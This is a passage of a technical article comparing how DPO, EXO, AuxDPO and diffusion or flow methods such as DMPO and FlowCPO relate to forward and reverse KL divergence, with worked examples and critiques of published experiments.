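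Suppose a trained policy prefers one correct answer to another by 99 to 1, and both have the same reward. If the reference model also preferred it by 99 to 1, then e = 0 and the target itself is concentrated. A different matching divergence would at best reproduce this imbalance, so to reduce it the developers would have to change the rewards, as MARA does, or the reference model. If the reference model preferred it by only 3 to 1, then e = log 33 ≈ 3.5 and the policy does not match its target. A better matching divergence, more capacity or better optimisation could help. The check does not show whether the cause is the divergence, the capacity, the optimisation or an error in the code's KL estimate.

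When many texts express the same answer, it is easier to compare groups of texts than individual ones. Developers can sample from both models, discard the failures and see how the remaining samples divide among answers or methods. With a yes-or-no reward, the target keeps the reference model's shares of the successful samples.

Li and colleagues built a model that answered database questions in five styles. After training with a reverse KL penalty, most of its outputs were in a single style. At small β, the target gives each style a share proportional to its original share times its pass rate, so one style could dominate the target only if it had dominated already or if the others nearly always failed. Since the original model used all five styles, the more likely explanation is that the trained model approximated the target poorly.

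The choice between 1 and 2 is less clear-cut than GX-Chen and colleagues suggest. Most of the collapsed runs settled on 1, which the original model produced more often, but that is the correct optimum only if the original model almost never produced 2. A run that settled on 2 would have missed its target altogether, because with equal rewards the target never gives more probability to the answer that was less likely under the original model.

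## Which divergence do DPO and its variants minimise?

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) states that direct preference optimisation (DPO) optimises a forward KL objective, and calls this the wrong direction for alignment. *Divergence Minimization Preference Optimization for Diffusion Model Alignment* (2025) repeats the claim when it proposes a reverse KL method for image models. The argument goes back to Ji and colleagues, whose proof covers only a generalised loss with an unlimited number of samples. Ordinary DPO minimises a KL divergence between actual and predicted preferences over pairs of outputs. The resulting policy may resemble the forward KL optimum, the reverse KL optimum or neither, depending on which outputs the annotators compared.

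### From the target to the loss

Solving the target formula for the reward gives

r(y) = β log(p_β(y)/π_ref(y)) + β log Z

Rafailov and colleagues, who introduced DPO in 2023, put the policy being trained in the place of p_β. Every policy then has an implicit reward, β log(π(y)/π_ref(y)), up to a constant. The constant cancels, as it did in f-DPO, and for a chosen output y_w and a rejected output y_l the difference in implicit reward is the margin

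m = β log(π(y_w)/π_ref(y_w)) − β log(π(y_l)/π_ref(y_l))

and the DPO loss is −log σ(m). This is the usual loss for fitting a reward model, with the implicit reward in place of a learned one.

If the policy can represent p_β, the annotators follow the Bradley–Terry model and there are enough comparisons to connect all the outputs, p_β has the lowest loss. If the policy can't represent p_β, none of the implicit rewards it can express is the true reward. In the three-output example, the lopsided policy (0.96, 0.02, 0.02) predicts that annotators prefer the first output to the bad one 77% of the time, close to the true 73%. But it predicts the same 77% for the first output against the equally good third one, where the true figure is 50%. DPO has to weigh such errors against each other, and the derivation doesn't show how it does so.

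The loss also does not depend on the absolute probabilities. At β = 0.1, making the chosen output 10 times less likely and the rejected one 1,000 times less likely raises m from 0 to 0.46 and lowers the loss from 0.69 to 0.49. The same change would raise the loss in supervised training on the chosen outputs, which minimises forward KL to the data.

Some variants add terms that act on each output separately. *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur* (2025) gives the formulas for two of them. Calibrated DPO pulls log(π/π_ref) towards 1/(2β) for the chosen output and −1/(2β) for the rejected one. Noise contrastive alignment constrains the ratios more gently. Under this method, if the model could set every ratio separately, an output that wins a share P of its comparisons would end with β log(π/π_ref) = log 2P, so one that wins half of them would keep its original probability.

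### The argument from many samples

Ji and colleagues extended DPO from pairs to groups of K outputs, which they sampled from the reference model and scored with a reward model. Each group has two sets of weights, both scaled to sum to one:

policy weights: aᵢ ∝ π(yᵢ)/π_ref(yᵢ)

target weights: bᵢ ∝ exp(r(yᵢ)/β)

The generalised DPO loss is the cross-entropy −Σᵢ bᵢ log aᵢ, which equals KL(b‖a) plus a constant. Efficient exact optimisation (EXO) minimises KL(a‖b) instead. A later method, f-PO, generalises both losses.

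As K grows, the average of π/π_ref over a group approaches 1, and the average of exp(r/β) approaches Z. The policy weight of an output yᵢ therefore approaches π(yᵢ)/(K π_ref(yᵢ)), and its target weight approaches p_β(yᵢ)/(K π_ref(yᵢ)). Since the samples come from π_ref, a sum using the policy weights becomes an average over the policy, and a sum using the target weights becomes an average over the target. In the limit, the generalised DPO loss has the gradient of forward KL, and the EXO loss has the gradient of reverse KL. EXO then moves the policy in the same direction as KL-regularised reinforcement learning for any architecture, by the identity between reverse KL and J.

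The full theorem splits β into β_π, an exponent on the policy's ratio to the reference model, and β_r, which divides the reward. If the policy is unrestricted, only their product affects the optimum. However, the theorem's divergences compare the target p_{β_r} with a reshaped policy proportional to π^{β_π} π_ref^{1−β_π}. Ordinary DPO corresponds to β_π = β and β_r = 1, so even with infinitely many samples, it would minimise the forward KL from p₁ to the reshaped policy. When the model has limited capacity, the policy that minimises this divergence can differ from the one that minimises KL(p_β‖π).

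### What the limit leaves out

Ordinary DPO has K = 2, far from the limit of infinite K. If the reward is yes-or-no and 10% of the reference model's outputs pass, 82% of random pairs contain two outputs with the same reward. Small groups are also a problem for EXO, because it estimates reverse KL, an average over the policy's outputs, from samples of the reference model. Once the policy is 3 nats from the reference model, its typical outputs are roughly 20 times as likely as they were under the reference model, so most groups of four will contain none of them.

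The theorem also assumes that outputs are sampled from the reference model, whereas a DPO dataset is fixed and may contain any selection of pairs. The earlier two-token policy, which outputs b with probability θ at each token, shows how much the selection can matter. With a reference model at θ = 0.5 and β ≈ 0.257, minimising forward KL left θ at 0.5, while minimising reverse KL moved it to about 0.024 or, by symmetry, 0.976.

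Let s = log((1 − θ)/θ). The margin of "aa" over a mixed output is βs, and the margin of "bb" over a mixed output is −βs. The true reward gap is 1 in both cases, so any change that improves one prediction makes the other worse. If the pairs come from the reference model, "aa" and "bb" appear equally often, their effects cancel, and DPO stays at θ = 0.5. Half of the policy's outputs are then bad, and J = 0.5. If the annotators only compare "aa" with mixed outputs, DPO can fit their preferences exactly by setting βs = 1, which gives θ = 0.02 and J ≈ 0.655, almost the best J this policy can reach. Changing only the choice of pairs therefore moves DPO from the forward KL optimum to very close to the reverse KL optimum.

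In *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, Shi, Song and colleagues (2025) analyse PILAF, a method for choosing pairs in an online version of DPO that collects new comparisons during training. PILAF samples some pairs from the current policy. In the others, one output comes from a version of the policy pushed further from the reference model and the other from a version pulled back towards it. With PILAF, the gradient of the DPO loss on each prompt is approximately proportional to the gradient of −J, and therefore to the gradient of reverse KL. The approximation gets worse as the range of rewards grows and as the implicit reward fits the true one less well, so it is least reliable when the policy is badly misspecified.

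### The two losses on a single pair

With only a chosen and a rejected output, the policy's weights are σ(m) and σ(−m). DPO uses the label (1, 0). EXO can't, because KL(a‖b) is infinite if the rejected output has a weight of zero, so Ji and colleagues smooth the label to (1 − ε, ε). Label smoothing works for DPO as well. The three gradients with respect to m are

DPO: −σ(−m)

smoothed DPO: σ(m) − (1 − ε)

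EXO: σ(m) σ(−m) [m − log((1 − ε)/ε)]

The table shows the gradients for ε = 0.01. A negative gradient means training raises the margin. The pairwise EXO formula in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* amounts to −log σ(−m), which would train the policy to prefer the rejected output.

| Margin m | DPO | Smoothed DPO | EXO |
|---|---|---|---|
| −5 | −0.99 | −0.98 | −0.06 |
| −2 | −0.88 | −0.87 | −0.69 |
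| 0 | −0.50 | −0.49 | −1.15 |
| 2 | −0.12 | −0.11 | −0.27 |
| 4.6 | −0.01 | 0 | 0 |
| 8 | −0.0003 | +0.01 | +0.001 |

DPO's gradient never reaches zero, so if the model can memorise the labels, the margins keep growing as long as training continues. EXO and smoothed DPO both stop at a margin of m = log 99 ≈ 4.6, so the stopping point comes from the smoothing, not the direction of KL.

The direction of the KL does affect the size of each loss's gradient during training. EXO barely corrects a pair that the policy has badly misordered, because the factor σ(m) is then close to zero. This is how reverse KL's weak penalty on omissions appears when there are only two outcomes. Such a weak correction could help if the pair is mislabelled, but could hurt if the policy is wrong. However, training starts at m = 0, where EXO's gradient is more than twice as large as DPO's, and few pairs may ever reach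 m = −5.

### When annotators disagree

Suppose that annotators prefer output A to output B with probability P, and that the dataset records each choice as a hard label. The DPO loss is linear in the label, so averaging over hard labels gives the same result as training on the soft label P. The margin that minimises the loss is log(P/(1 − P)), which is the true reward gap under the Bradley–Terry model. Hard labels therefore don't break the link between DPO and forward KL.

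The EXO loss depends on the logarithm of the label. Averaging this loss over the annotators' choices and setting the gradient to zero gives a margin of (2P − 1) log((1 − ε)/ε). The next table uses ε = 0.001, as in Ji and colleagues' experiments.

| Share who prefer A | DPO margin | EXO margin |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.41 | 1.38 |
| 75% | 1.10 | 3.45 |
| 90% | 2.20 | 5.53 |

At the same nominal β, EXO's target margins are about three times as large as DPO's, so EXO is similar to DPO with a β about a third as large. Smoothing DPO with the same ε would hardly change its margins in this table.

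EXO's margins aren't consistent with each other. If A beats B by one unit of reward and B beats C by one unit, the best margin for each pair is 3.19, but the best margin for A over C is 5.26, not their sum of 6.38. Even a policy with unlimited capacity couldn't satisfy all three. The pairwise form of EXO therefore has no general guarantee of reaching p_β, although the version with a reward model and many samples has one.

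### What the EXO experiments compared

The experiments date from 2024 and are now mostly of historical interest. In the first, Ji and colleagues trained GPT-2 large to continue film reviews from the IMDB dataset with positive sentiment. They took a sentiment classifier's log-odds as the true reward and plotted it against KL(π‖π_ref) for checkpoints saved during training, using 512 test prompts with four completions each.

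EXO earned more reward than DPO at the same KL, with both pairs and groups. DPO improved when it moved from pairs to groups of K = 4, then got worse at K = 8, while EXO's curve appeared to be converging. Ji and colleagues take the decline as a sign of mean-seeking, since a larger K brings DPO's loss closer to forward KL. That would fit the theorem, but two group sizes are weak evidence of a trend. The plot also favours reverse KL by design, because its axes are the two terms of J and, by the identity, minimising reverse KL gives the best possible curve. It doesn't show which outputs a policy has dropped.

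They also drew 256 outputs from the reference model for each of several prompts, and estimated how much more or less probable each output was under the trained policies and the target than under the reference model. EXO followed the target closely on outputs that were likely under the reference model, while DPO gave too much probability to unlikely ones. We would expect this pattern from forward KL under limited capacity, but DPO was learning from pairs in this test, where the theorem doesn't apply.

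They used Pythia 2.8B for summaries of Reddit posts (the TL;DR dataset) and helpful dialogue, and asked GPT-4 to compare each model's outputs with the ones annotators had chosen. The baselines included proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, and picking the highest-scoring of 128 outputs from the reference model. The table gives the percentage of comparisons each method won.

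| Method | Summaries | Dialogue |
|---|---|---|
| DPO, from preferences | 30.5 | 37.0 |
| EXO, from preferences | 55.0 | 51.0 |
| DPO, with a reward model | 41.0 | 49.0 |
| PPO, with a reward model | 52.0 | 52.0 |
| EXO, with a reward model | 64.0 | 60.0 |
| Best of 128 | 60.0 | 63.0 |

GPT-4 judged 100 prompts per method, so each figure has a standard error of about five points. The gap of 24.5 points between EXO and DPO on summaries is too large to be chance. But it doesn't isolate the effect of the divergence, because only EXO used smoothed labels and the same β_π of 0.5 restrains DPO much more than EXO. Running DPO with smoothed labels would have tested the first difference, and a separate search over β for DPO would have tested the second.

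The comparison with a reward model is cleaner because both methods used groups of four, the same scores and the same β_π and β_r, and differed only in the order of the two distributions. EXO won by 23 points on summaries and 11 on dialogue, so the order evidently matters in small groups. It is less clear that the divergence between whole policies is the reason. PPO also minimises reverse KL in theory, yet it scored 12 points below EXO on summaries, and DPO scored about as far below PPO. PPO and EXO may also have had different targets, since PPO's default β was 0.1 and the product of EXO's β_π and β_r was 0.05.

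A further test varied β_π and β_r while keeping their product at 0.05. EXO won between 57.5% and 60.0% of dialogue comparisons in three of the four settings. It won 52.0% in the fourth, where β_π = 1 and EXO's limit is exactly the usual objective J. The drop could be due to chance, but it does not support the idea that EXO does well because it optimises J more faithfully.

Ji and colleagues trained ChatGLM2-6B to follow instructions, using 83,000 annotated pairs. EXO beat its closest competitor by 10 points when GPT-4 judged the responses and by 5 points when human annotators did.

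### DPO as a projection of rewards

Later theoretical work describes DPO without any limit in K. In *Reveal the Mystery of DPO*, Su, Zhu and colleagues (2025) sort alignment losses by whether they compare whole policies, rewards, differences between rewards, or preference probabilities. They place DPO in the last group and claim that its target is not p_β. That claim can't hold in general, because Shi and colleagues and Gopalan and colleagues both prove that DPO reaches the same optimum as KL-regularised reinforcement learning when Bradley–Terry data is unlimited and the policy can represent p_β.

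That other paper deals mainly with policies that can't represent the target. Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025), in *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, show that for any architecture the DPO policy minimises

Σ n(y, y′) KL(P\*(y beats y′)‖P_π(y beats y′))

where n(y, y′) is the number of times the dataset compares the two outputs, P\* is the true probability of each result and P_π is the probability that the implicit reward predicts. The truth comes first, so each term is a forward KL, but between distributions with only two outcomes. (Gopalan and colleagues call it reverse KL, and Su and colleagues also swap the two names.) The policy's own probabilities don't enter the weights, and neither do the target's. The weights come from the dataset.

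Their main example has three outputs with rewards 2, 3 and 1. The reference model is uniform, and the available policies are proportional to (e^θ, e^−θ, 1), so making the first output more likely makes the second less likely, even though the second has the highest reward. They prove their result for large β. At β = 10, the numbers are as follows.

| Training | θ | Probabilities | Average reward |
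|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | (0.33, 0.33, 0.33) | 2.00 |
| DPO, nearly all pairs first against third | 0.10 | (0.37, 0.30, 0.33) | 1.97 |
| DPO, nearly all pairs first against second | −0.05 | (0.32, 0.35, 0.33) | 2.02 |
| Forward KL to p_β | −0.05 | (0.32, 0.35, 0.33) | 2.02 |
| Maximising J | −0.05 | (0.32, 0.35, 0.33) | 2.02 |

When most comparisons are between the first and third outputs, DPO correctly learns that the first is better. But the policy can fit this preference only by raising θ, which lowers both the probability of the best output and the average reward. Minimising either forward or reverse KL would have lowered θ, so this is a counterexample to the claim that DPO minimises forward KL between the target and the policy. The example assumes unlimited data, an exact minimum and a reference model that gives each output a probability of one third, so the failure isn't due to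 noise, a poor optimiser or missing coverage.

Gopalan and colleagues' remedy, AuxDPO, adds an adjustable offset to the implicit reward of each output in the dataset. A penalty restricts the offsets to changes in reward that would not alter the best policy under J when β is large. In the example, the first and second outputs must therefore share an offset. If both get 1.5 and the third gets 0, then at θ = −0.05 the adjusted rewards are 1, 2 and 0. The gaps between these rewards equal the true gaps, so the fit is perfect whatever the mix of pairs, and the policy is close to the one that maximises J.

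One experiment compared DPO with AuxDPO by training Llama 3.1 8B on UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset, and testing it on MMLU-Pro, a set of multiple-choice questions from many subjects. The original model answered 25.4% correctly, DPO raised this to 27.1% and AuxDPO to 39.3%. With training on MMLU-Pro questions instead, DPO reached 46.6% and AuxDPO 52.0%. The gains fit the theory but don't confirm it, because AuxDPO's offset for every output could also help by absorbing mislabelled pairs. The comparison did not include EXO.

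### When a separate reward model helps

Shi and colleagues ask when DPO does better or worse than the two-stage method, which first fits a reward model and then maximises J. They assume unlimited data and exact optimisation, and score each final policy by its J under the true reward.

| | Reward model can represent the true reward | Reward model cannot |
|---|---|---|
| Policy can represent the target | both reach the optimum | DPO is at least as good |
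| Policy cannot | two-stage is at least as good | either can win |

The direction of KL matters for the other methods only in the bottom-left case. There, the two-stage method learns the true reward and then finds the policy with the lowest reverse KL to the true target. DPO can only learn a reward that its policy can express, and the policy is exactly optimal for that reward. A DPO policy therefore always has zero forward and reverse KL to the target for its own implicit reward, and all of its error is in that reward.

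If the reward model can express exactly the same rewards as the policy does implicitly, the two methods give policies of equal quality, because the reward model then compresses the rewards in the same way. In practice a reward model's task is probably easier, because it only has to score finished texts, while a DPO policy must encode, at each token, how good the possible continuations are. Shi and colleagues show that DPO can also need more data. In a two-token task where the reward depends on only k of d features, a reward model can learn from a number of comparisons that grows with k log d, while DPO needs a number that grows with d.

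Shi and colleagues varied capacity directly. They fine-tuned GPT-2 large on a public safety dataset, used an existing harmlessness model as the true reward, and repeated each run with three seeds. To weaken the policy, they froze the first half of its layers. To weaken the reward model, they trained only its last block and its output layer. Reinforcement learning beat online DPO when a weak policy was trained on the true reward. DPO won when only the reward model was weak, and also when both were weak, which they attributed to the reward model being weaker than the policy. Freezing layers also changes the path of training, so the test can't fully separate the effects of capacity and optimisation.

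Collecting fresh comparisons doesn't necessarily close the gap between DPO and the two-stage method. Shi and colleagues prove that, for some misspecified policies, online DPO with the PILAF sampler does no better than ordinary DPO and strictly worse than the two-stage method. They suggest that a limited reward model may explain why DPO beat PPO in the original DPO paper, where PPO used a reward model that was initialised from GPT-2 large and trained for only three epochs.

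## How does the choice play out in diffusion and flow models?

A diffusion model generates an image by removing noise in many small steps, going from pure noise x_T to a slightly cleaner image x_{T−1}, then x_{T−2}, and so on to the finished image x₀. Each step samples from a Gaussian. A neural network trained to predict the noise in partly noisy images determines the mean, and a fixed schedule determines the variance. A flow model learns a velocity instead. In the version that Han and colleagues use, training mixes an image x₀ with noise ε to get x_t = (1 − t)x₀ + tε, and the network learns to predict the velocity ε − x₀. Generation follows the learned velocity backward, from noise to an image.

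The probability of a finished image is hard to compute in both diffusion and flow models. Many denoising paths can end at the same image, so a diffusion model's probability for it is an integral over all of them. For a flow model, computing the probability requires solving a differential equation for each image. The probability of a whole diffusion path is easier to compute because it is the product of the Gaussian densities of its steps, so alignment methods usually compare paths or single steps.

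### Gaussian steps are symmetric

For two Gaussians with means a and b and the same variance σ² in every direction,

KL = ‖a − b‖² / (2σ²)

The policy and the reference model use the same variance schedule, so from a given noisy image, their next steps are Gaussians with the same variance. The forward and reverse KL between these Gaussians are therefore equal.

The direction can matter again when we add up the steps. Over whole paths, the reverse KL from the policy π to a target p is

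KL(π‖p) = Σ_t E_{x_t∼π}[KL(π(x_{t−1}|x_t)‖p(x_{t−1}|x_t))] + constant

The constant comes from the starting noise, which training doesn't change. Forward KL swaps the two distributions in each step's KL and averages over noisy images from the target's paths instead of the policy's. If each step's KL is the same in both directions, forward and reverse KL differ only in which noisy images they average over. Suppose that half of the target's paths, but only 5% of the policy's, pass through a region where the KL between the policy's next step and the target's is 2 nats. That step adds 1 nat to forward KL and only 0.1 to reverse KL.

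The target's own steps need not be Gaussian. Reweighting the reference model's paths by exp(r(x₀)/β) gives

p(x_{t−1}|x_t) ∝ π_ref(x_{t−1}|x_t) · E_ref[exp(r(x₀)/β) | x_{t−1}]

If the logarithm of the last factor is nearly linear over the width of one step, the factor only shifts the mean, and the symmetry holds approximately. This approximation works well when there are many small steps. The distribution for a large step can have two peaks, and forward and reverse KL then give different fits, as in the textbook example of fitting one Gaussian to two peaks.

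Over many steps, a diffusion model can still produce several distinct kinds of image, so the example doesn't describe its overall output. The model's capacity is limited mainly by the network that predicts the means.

### DMPO and Diffusion-DPO

Diffusion-DPO, which Wallace and colleagues introduced in 2023, applies DPO to denoising paths. It adds noise to a preferred and a dispreferred image and measures the squared error e of the model's noise prediction for each. The margin is

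u = −κ[(e_π(preferred) − e_ref(preferred)) − (e_π(dispreferred) − e_ref(dispreferred))]

where κ combines β, the number of steps and a weighting factor. The loss is −log σ(u), so training reduces the error on preferred images relative to the error on dispreferred ones.

*Divergence Minimization Preference Optimization for Diffusion Model Alignment* (DMPO) calls this a forward KL method and blames its mean-seeking for blurry or diluted images. The proof adapts the many-sample argument of Ji and colleagues to paths. DMPO's own loss is the pairwise EXO loss with the same margin:

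σ(u) log(σ(u)/(1 − α)) + σ(−u) log(σ(−u)/α)

α is the smoothing constant called ε earlier. DMPO and Diffusion-DPO both add noise to images from a fixed dataset, so neither samples noisy images from the policy or the exact target. They also compute the same prediction errors. The path formula's distinction between forward and reverse KL therefore disappears, and the two losses differ only in how strongly they weight each pair. The earlier table for EXO and DPO gives these weights for α = 0.01. With α = 0.1, DMPO's initial gradient is only 0.55, close to Diffusion-DPO's 0.50, and it falls to zero at u ≈ 2.2.

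A second theorem states that DMPO follows the gradient of KL-regularised reinforcement learning if β = 1 and each prompt has many samples from the reference model. But the experiments used pairs of images, which came from SDXL-beta and Dreamlike, a fine-tuned version of Stable Diffusion 1.5 (SD1.5).

The practical loss also relies on Jensen's inequality to move the average over steps outside the loss, and this requires a convex function. The Diffusion-DPO loss is convex everywhere, but with α = 0.01 the DMPO loss is convex only for u between about −0.4 and 5.6. The DMPO paper argues that training stays in this range because u starts near zero and rises. But u varies between images and noise levels, and with κ = 2,000 a difference of 0.0002 in squared error changes u by 0.4. The practical loss may therefore fail to be an upper bound for pairs that the model orders wrongly.

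The paper illustrates the two behaviours with a small diffusion model trained on points in the plane. The pretraining data had mean (3, 3) and variance 2. The preferred points came from two Gaussians with variance 1, 60% around (4.3, 4.3) and 40% around (1.8, 1.8), and the undesirable points came from a Gaussian around (4.5, 0.8). After training, Diffusion-DPO's samples avoided the undesirable region but spread out fairly evenly, while DMPO's concentrated on the larger preferred peak.

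The paper treats the preferred mixture as the target, but DPO's target also depends on the pretraining distribution and the undesirable points. If each pair combines independent draws from the preferred and undesirable sets, the optimum at β = 1 is the pretraining density multiplied by the ratio of the preferred density to the undesirable one. About 98% of its probability lies around (2.6, 10), far from both preferred peaks. DMPO's closeness to the larger preferred peak therefore doesn't show that it approximated its target better. If the preferred mixture were the target, DMPO would have largely missed 40% of it.

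### The image results

The paper's main experiments used 851,293 preference pairs from Pick-a-Pic V2, a public dataset. The table gives results on that dataset's test prompts for SD1.5, its larger successor SDXL and the newer flow model Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium (SD3.5-M). PickScore is a model that predicts which images people prefer. The last column gives the share of prompts on which DMPO's image had a higher PickScore than Diffusion-DPO's.

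| Base model | Before alignment | Supervised | Diffusion-DPO | DMPO | DMPO wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SD1.5 | 0.2066 | 0.2124 | 0.2106 | 0.2165 | 73.4% |
| SDXL | 0.2203 | 0.2224 | 0.2256 | 0.2264 | 51.5% |
| SD3.5-M | 0.2223 | not tested | 0.2281 | 0.2294 | 54.5% |

DMPO had the highest average PickScore for every base model on all three sets of test prompts, but its advantage over Diffusion-DPO was large only on SD1.5. On ImageReward, another preference model, DMPO scored 0.54 and Diffusion-DPO 0.08 with SD1.5, compared with 1.25 and 1.22 with SD3.5-M. In a study with 100 prompts and 1,500 human judgements, annotators also preferred DMPO's SD1.5 images to those of every baseline.

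The supervised column casts doubt on the explanation. Supervised training on preferred images minimises a bound on forward KL to the data, so it should also suffer from mean-seeking. Yet on SD1.5 it beat Diffusion-DPO on both measures, probably because many of the images came from the stronger SDXL-beta. With SDXL as the base model, there was less to gain from imitating the images, and Diffusion-DPO did better. The training data seem to explain this reversal better than the direction of KL does.

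The comparison was also not entirely even, because the paper used released Diffusion-DPO checkpoints for SD1.5 and SDXL but searched over α and κ for DMPO using PickScore on two of the three test sets. As with EXO, the comparison lacks a DPO control with smoothed labels and its own hyperparameter search.

### FlowCPO's two targets

FlowCPO, which Han and colleagues proposed in September 2026, uses forward KL to learn from both preferred and dispreferred images. It defines two targets:

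preferred: π⁺(x) ∝ π_ref(x) σ(2ωr(x))

dispreferred: π⁻(x) ∝ π_ref(x) σ(−2ωr(x))

where ω controls how sharply the targets depend on reward. The preferred target differs from p_β because σ levels off at high rewards, whereas the exponential keeps growing. In the three-output example with 2ω = 1/β, π⁺ is about (0.40, 0.21, 0.40), so the bad output keeps 21% instead of 2%. Adding a constant to every reward also changes π⁺, although it has no effect on p_β. In practice, Han and colleagues generated 16 images per prompt with the reference model and took the best and worst as samples from the two targets, so the constant didn't matter.

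The ideal objective is KL(π⁺‖π_θ⁺) + λ KL(π⁻‖π_θ⁻), where π_θ⁺ and π_θ⁻ are two models that share one trainable velocity v. Their velocities are

preferred branch: v_old + c(v − v_old)

dispreferred branch: v_old − c(v − v_old)

Here v_old is a running average of recent versions of the model, and c (β in the paper) sets how far each branch moves from it. Because the branches mirror each other around v_old, training the second one to produce bad images pushes v away from those images.

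Han and colleagues replace each forward KL with the squared error of its branch's velocity. They prove that this error plus a constant is an upper bound on the branch's average negative log-likelihood, given smoothness conditions on the velocity. They add that the two objectives may have different minimisers when the model comes from a restricted family. So with limited capacity, FlowCPO may not find the best policy under forward KL.

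FlowCPO is also closely related to FlowDPO, the flow version of Diffusion-DPO. When λ = 1, the FlowCPO loss is c times a simplified FlowDPO loss, plus two terms that depend on the squared distance between v and v_old. These two terms have zero gradient when v = v_old, which is the case at the start of training. Every pair also has zero margin at that point, so FlowDPO and DMPO weight all pairs equally. Given the same images and the same weighting of noise levels, all three methods therefore take their first step in the same direction.

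The two papers label DPO differently. Han and colleagues describe FlowDPO as "implicit reverse KL" because DPO starts from the usual reinforcement learning objective, though they call this connection heuristic. The DMPO paper calls Diffusion-DPO forward KL because of how it behaves in the limit of many samples. Neither label describes what the loss minimises on a fixed set of pairs.

Han and colleagues trained SD3.5-M separately for each task and averaged five runs. On GenEval, which tests whether images contain the requested objects and attributes, FlowCPO scored 0.84, FlowDPO 0.81 and supervised training on preferred images 0.74. For legible text, the scores were 0.87, 0.74 and 0.70. When the training images came from other models, FlowCPO still had the best GenEval score, but supervised training did better on several preference scores.

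The ablation varied how dispreferred images enter the loss. Classifier-free guidance strengthens the prompt's influence during sampling, and a scale of 1 means no extra guidance. The matching rows use c = 0.5.

| Use of dispreferred images | λ | GenEval, guidance 1 | GenEval, guidance 3 | ImageReward, guidance 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore them | 0 | 0.59 | 0.72 | 1.03 |
| Repel the model from them | −0.1 | 0.64 | 0.77 | 1.07 |
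| Repel the model from them | −1 | 0.25 | 0.70 | −0.28 |
| Match them with the mirrored branch | 0.1 | 0.63 | 0.78 | 1.04 |
| Match them with the mirrored branch | 1 | 0.76 | 0.84 | 1.01 |

Training diverged at λ = 10 and λ = −10. A loss that repels the model from bad images can fall without limit as its predictions on them get worse, while the matching loss can't fall below zero. The ablation therefore supports using the mirrored branch with a moderate weight. It doesn't compare forward and reverse KL, since every row uses forward KL.

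### Forward KL as a penalty in control tasks

Shan, Fan and colleagues (2024), in *Forward KL Regularized Preference Optimization for Aligning Diffusion Policies*, report an advantage for forward KL in diffusion models that generate actions for simulated robots. They first trained a model to imitate a dataset of behaviour, then aligned it with preferences between short segments of behaviour, using KL(π_ref‖π) as the penalty. This paper and DMPO could both be right despite the apparent conflict, because they change different divergences. The forward KL penalty is a regularising divergence, so it changes the target, whereas DMPO keeps the target of the usual penalty and tries to change the matching divergence.

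In practice, the forward KL penalty adds the model's average denoising error on the original dataset to the preference loss. Shan and colleagues argue that the reference terms in Diffusion-DPO cannot replace this penalty. As with ordinary DPO, the loss can fall while preferred and dispreferred segments both become less likely, which in a diffusion model means that the denoising errors on both rise.

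The table shows the percentage change in success rate (first three tasks) or return (last three) during alignment.

| Task | Forward KL penalty | Reverse KL penalty | No penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open a door | +40.0 | +21.7 | −42.1 |
| Open a drawer | +47.2 | +6.9 | −73.7 |
| Press a button | +58.6 | +60.9 | −100.0 |
| Walker2d (walking) | +75.4 | −88.7 | −95.1 |
| Hopper (hopping) | +64.8 | −33.9 | −98.4 |
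| HalfCheetah (running) | +14.9 | −45.3 | −100.6 |

Shan and colleagues plot denoising errors for two tasks. In both, the errors on good and bad segments stayed near their starting level with the forward KL version and rose noticeably with the reverse KL version. These errors measure how well the policy still covers the dataset, which includes bad segments, so they don't measure the variety of successful behaviour.

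The forward KL version also drops the reference model from the preference term, so the experiment changes more than the direction of the penalty. Adding the same denoising error to ordinary Diffusion-DPO would show how much of the benefit comes from continued training on the dataset.

A two-dimensional test by Shan and colleagues suggests that continued training on the dataset matters more than the penalty in the exact objective. The reward grew without limit in one direction, and the reverse KL version produced many samples outside the data, while the forward KL version mostly stayed within it. In theory, the exact objective with a forward KL penalty has no maximum here, because the policy could move a tiny probability ever further out and gain unlimited reward for almost no penalty. The exact objective with a reverse KL penalty does have an optimum, which moves each Gaussian peak of variance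 s² a distance s²/β towards higher reward. Some of the reverse KL version's samples outside the data may therefore come from the optimum itself. The forward KL version probably stayed close to the data because its practical loss replaces the unlimited reward with preferences over a fixed set of pairs and keeps training on the dataset.

### Preference scores and diversity

The DMPO paper claims greater diversity but reports no measure of it. PickScore and the other automatic measures score images one at a time, so a model that always produced the same excellent image for a prompt would score well.

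Han and colleagues measured diversity by generating eight images per prompt and calculating the Vendi Score, which is roughly the effective number of different images. The score ranges from 1, when all eight are identical, to 8, when they have nothing in common.

| Training goal | Guidance | SD3.5-M before alignment | Supervised | FlowDPO | FlowCPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GenEval | 1.0 | 2.16 | 1.82 | 1.89 | 1.74 |
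| GenEval | 4.5 | 1.65 | 1.45 | 1.56 | 1.48 |
| Legible text | 1.0 | 2.31 | 2.24 | 2.51 | 2.06 |
| Legible text | 4.5 | 1.78 | 1.50 | 1.63 | 1.50 |
| General preference | 1.0 | 2.28 | 1.97 | 1.87 | 1.89 |
| General preference | 4.5 | 1.77 | 1.55 | 1.60 | 1.53 |

FlowCPO and supervised training were each less diverse than FlowDPO in five of the six comparisons. Both are forward KL methods, so their mass-covering reputation would suggest more diversity. But low quality can also raise the Vendi Score, which measures diversity. Without extra guidance, FlowDPO's text model had a Vendi Score of 2.51, higher than the original model's, but its text accuracy was 0.51, compared with 0.83 for FlowCPO.

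FlowCPO compares more favourably with FlowDPO at similar quality, because it needs less guidance. Its text model at guidance 1.0 was more accurate than FlowDPO's at guidance 4.5 (0.83 against 0.75) and more diverse (2.06 against 1.63). In the same comparison on GenEval and general preference, FlowCPO was more diverse but had lower quality.

The Vendi Score also cannot measure how well a model covers its target. Picking the best of 16 images may already have made the preferred set less diverse than the reference model's output. Comparing each trained model's images with that preferred set would show whether the model had lost variety present in its target.

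## What do the divergences between forward and reverse KL offer?

Training on forward KL strongly raises the probability of outputs the policy has made far too rare, while training on reverse KL strongly lowers the probability of outputs it has made far too common. Jensen–Shannon divergence, total variation and the α-divergences weaken one or both of these effects. This can make training steadier, but the resulting policy isn't always a compromise between the two KL solutions.

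### How much weight an output gets

All the f-divergences have the same kind of gradient. Differentiating Σ_y p(y) f(π(y)/p(y)) cancels the factor p(y) and leaves

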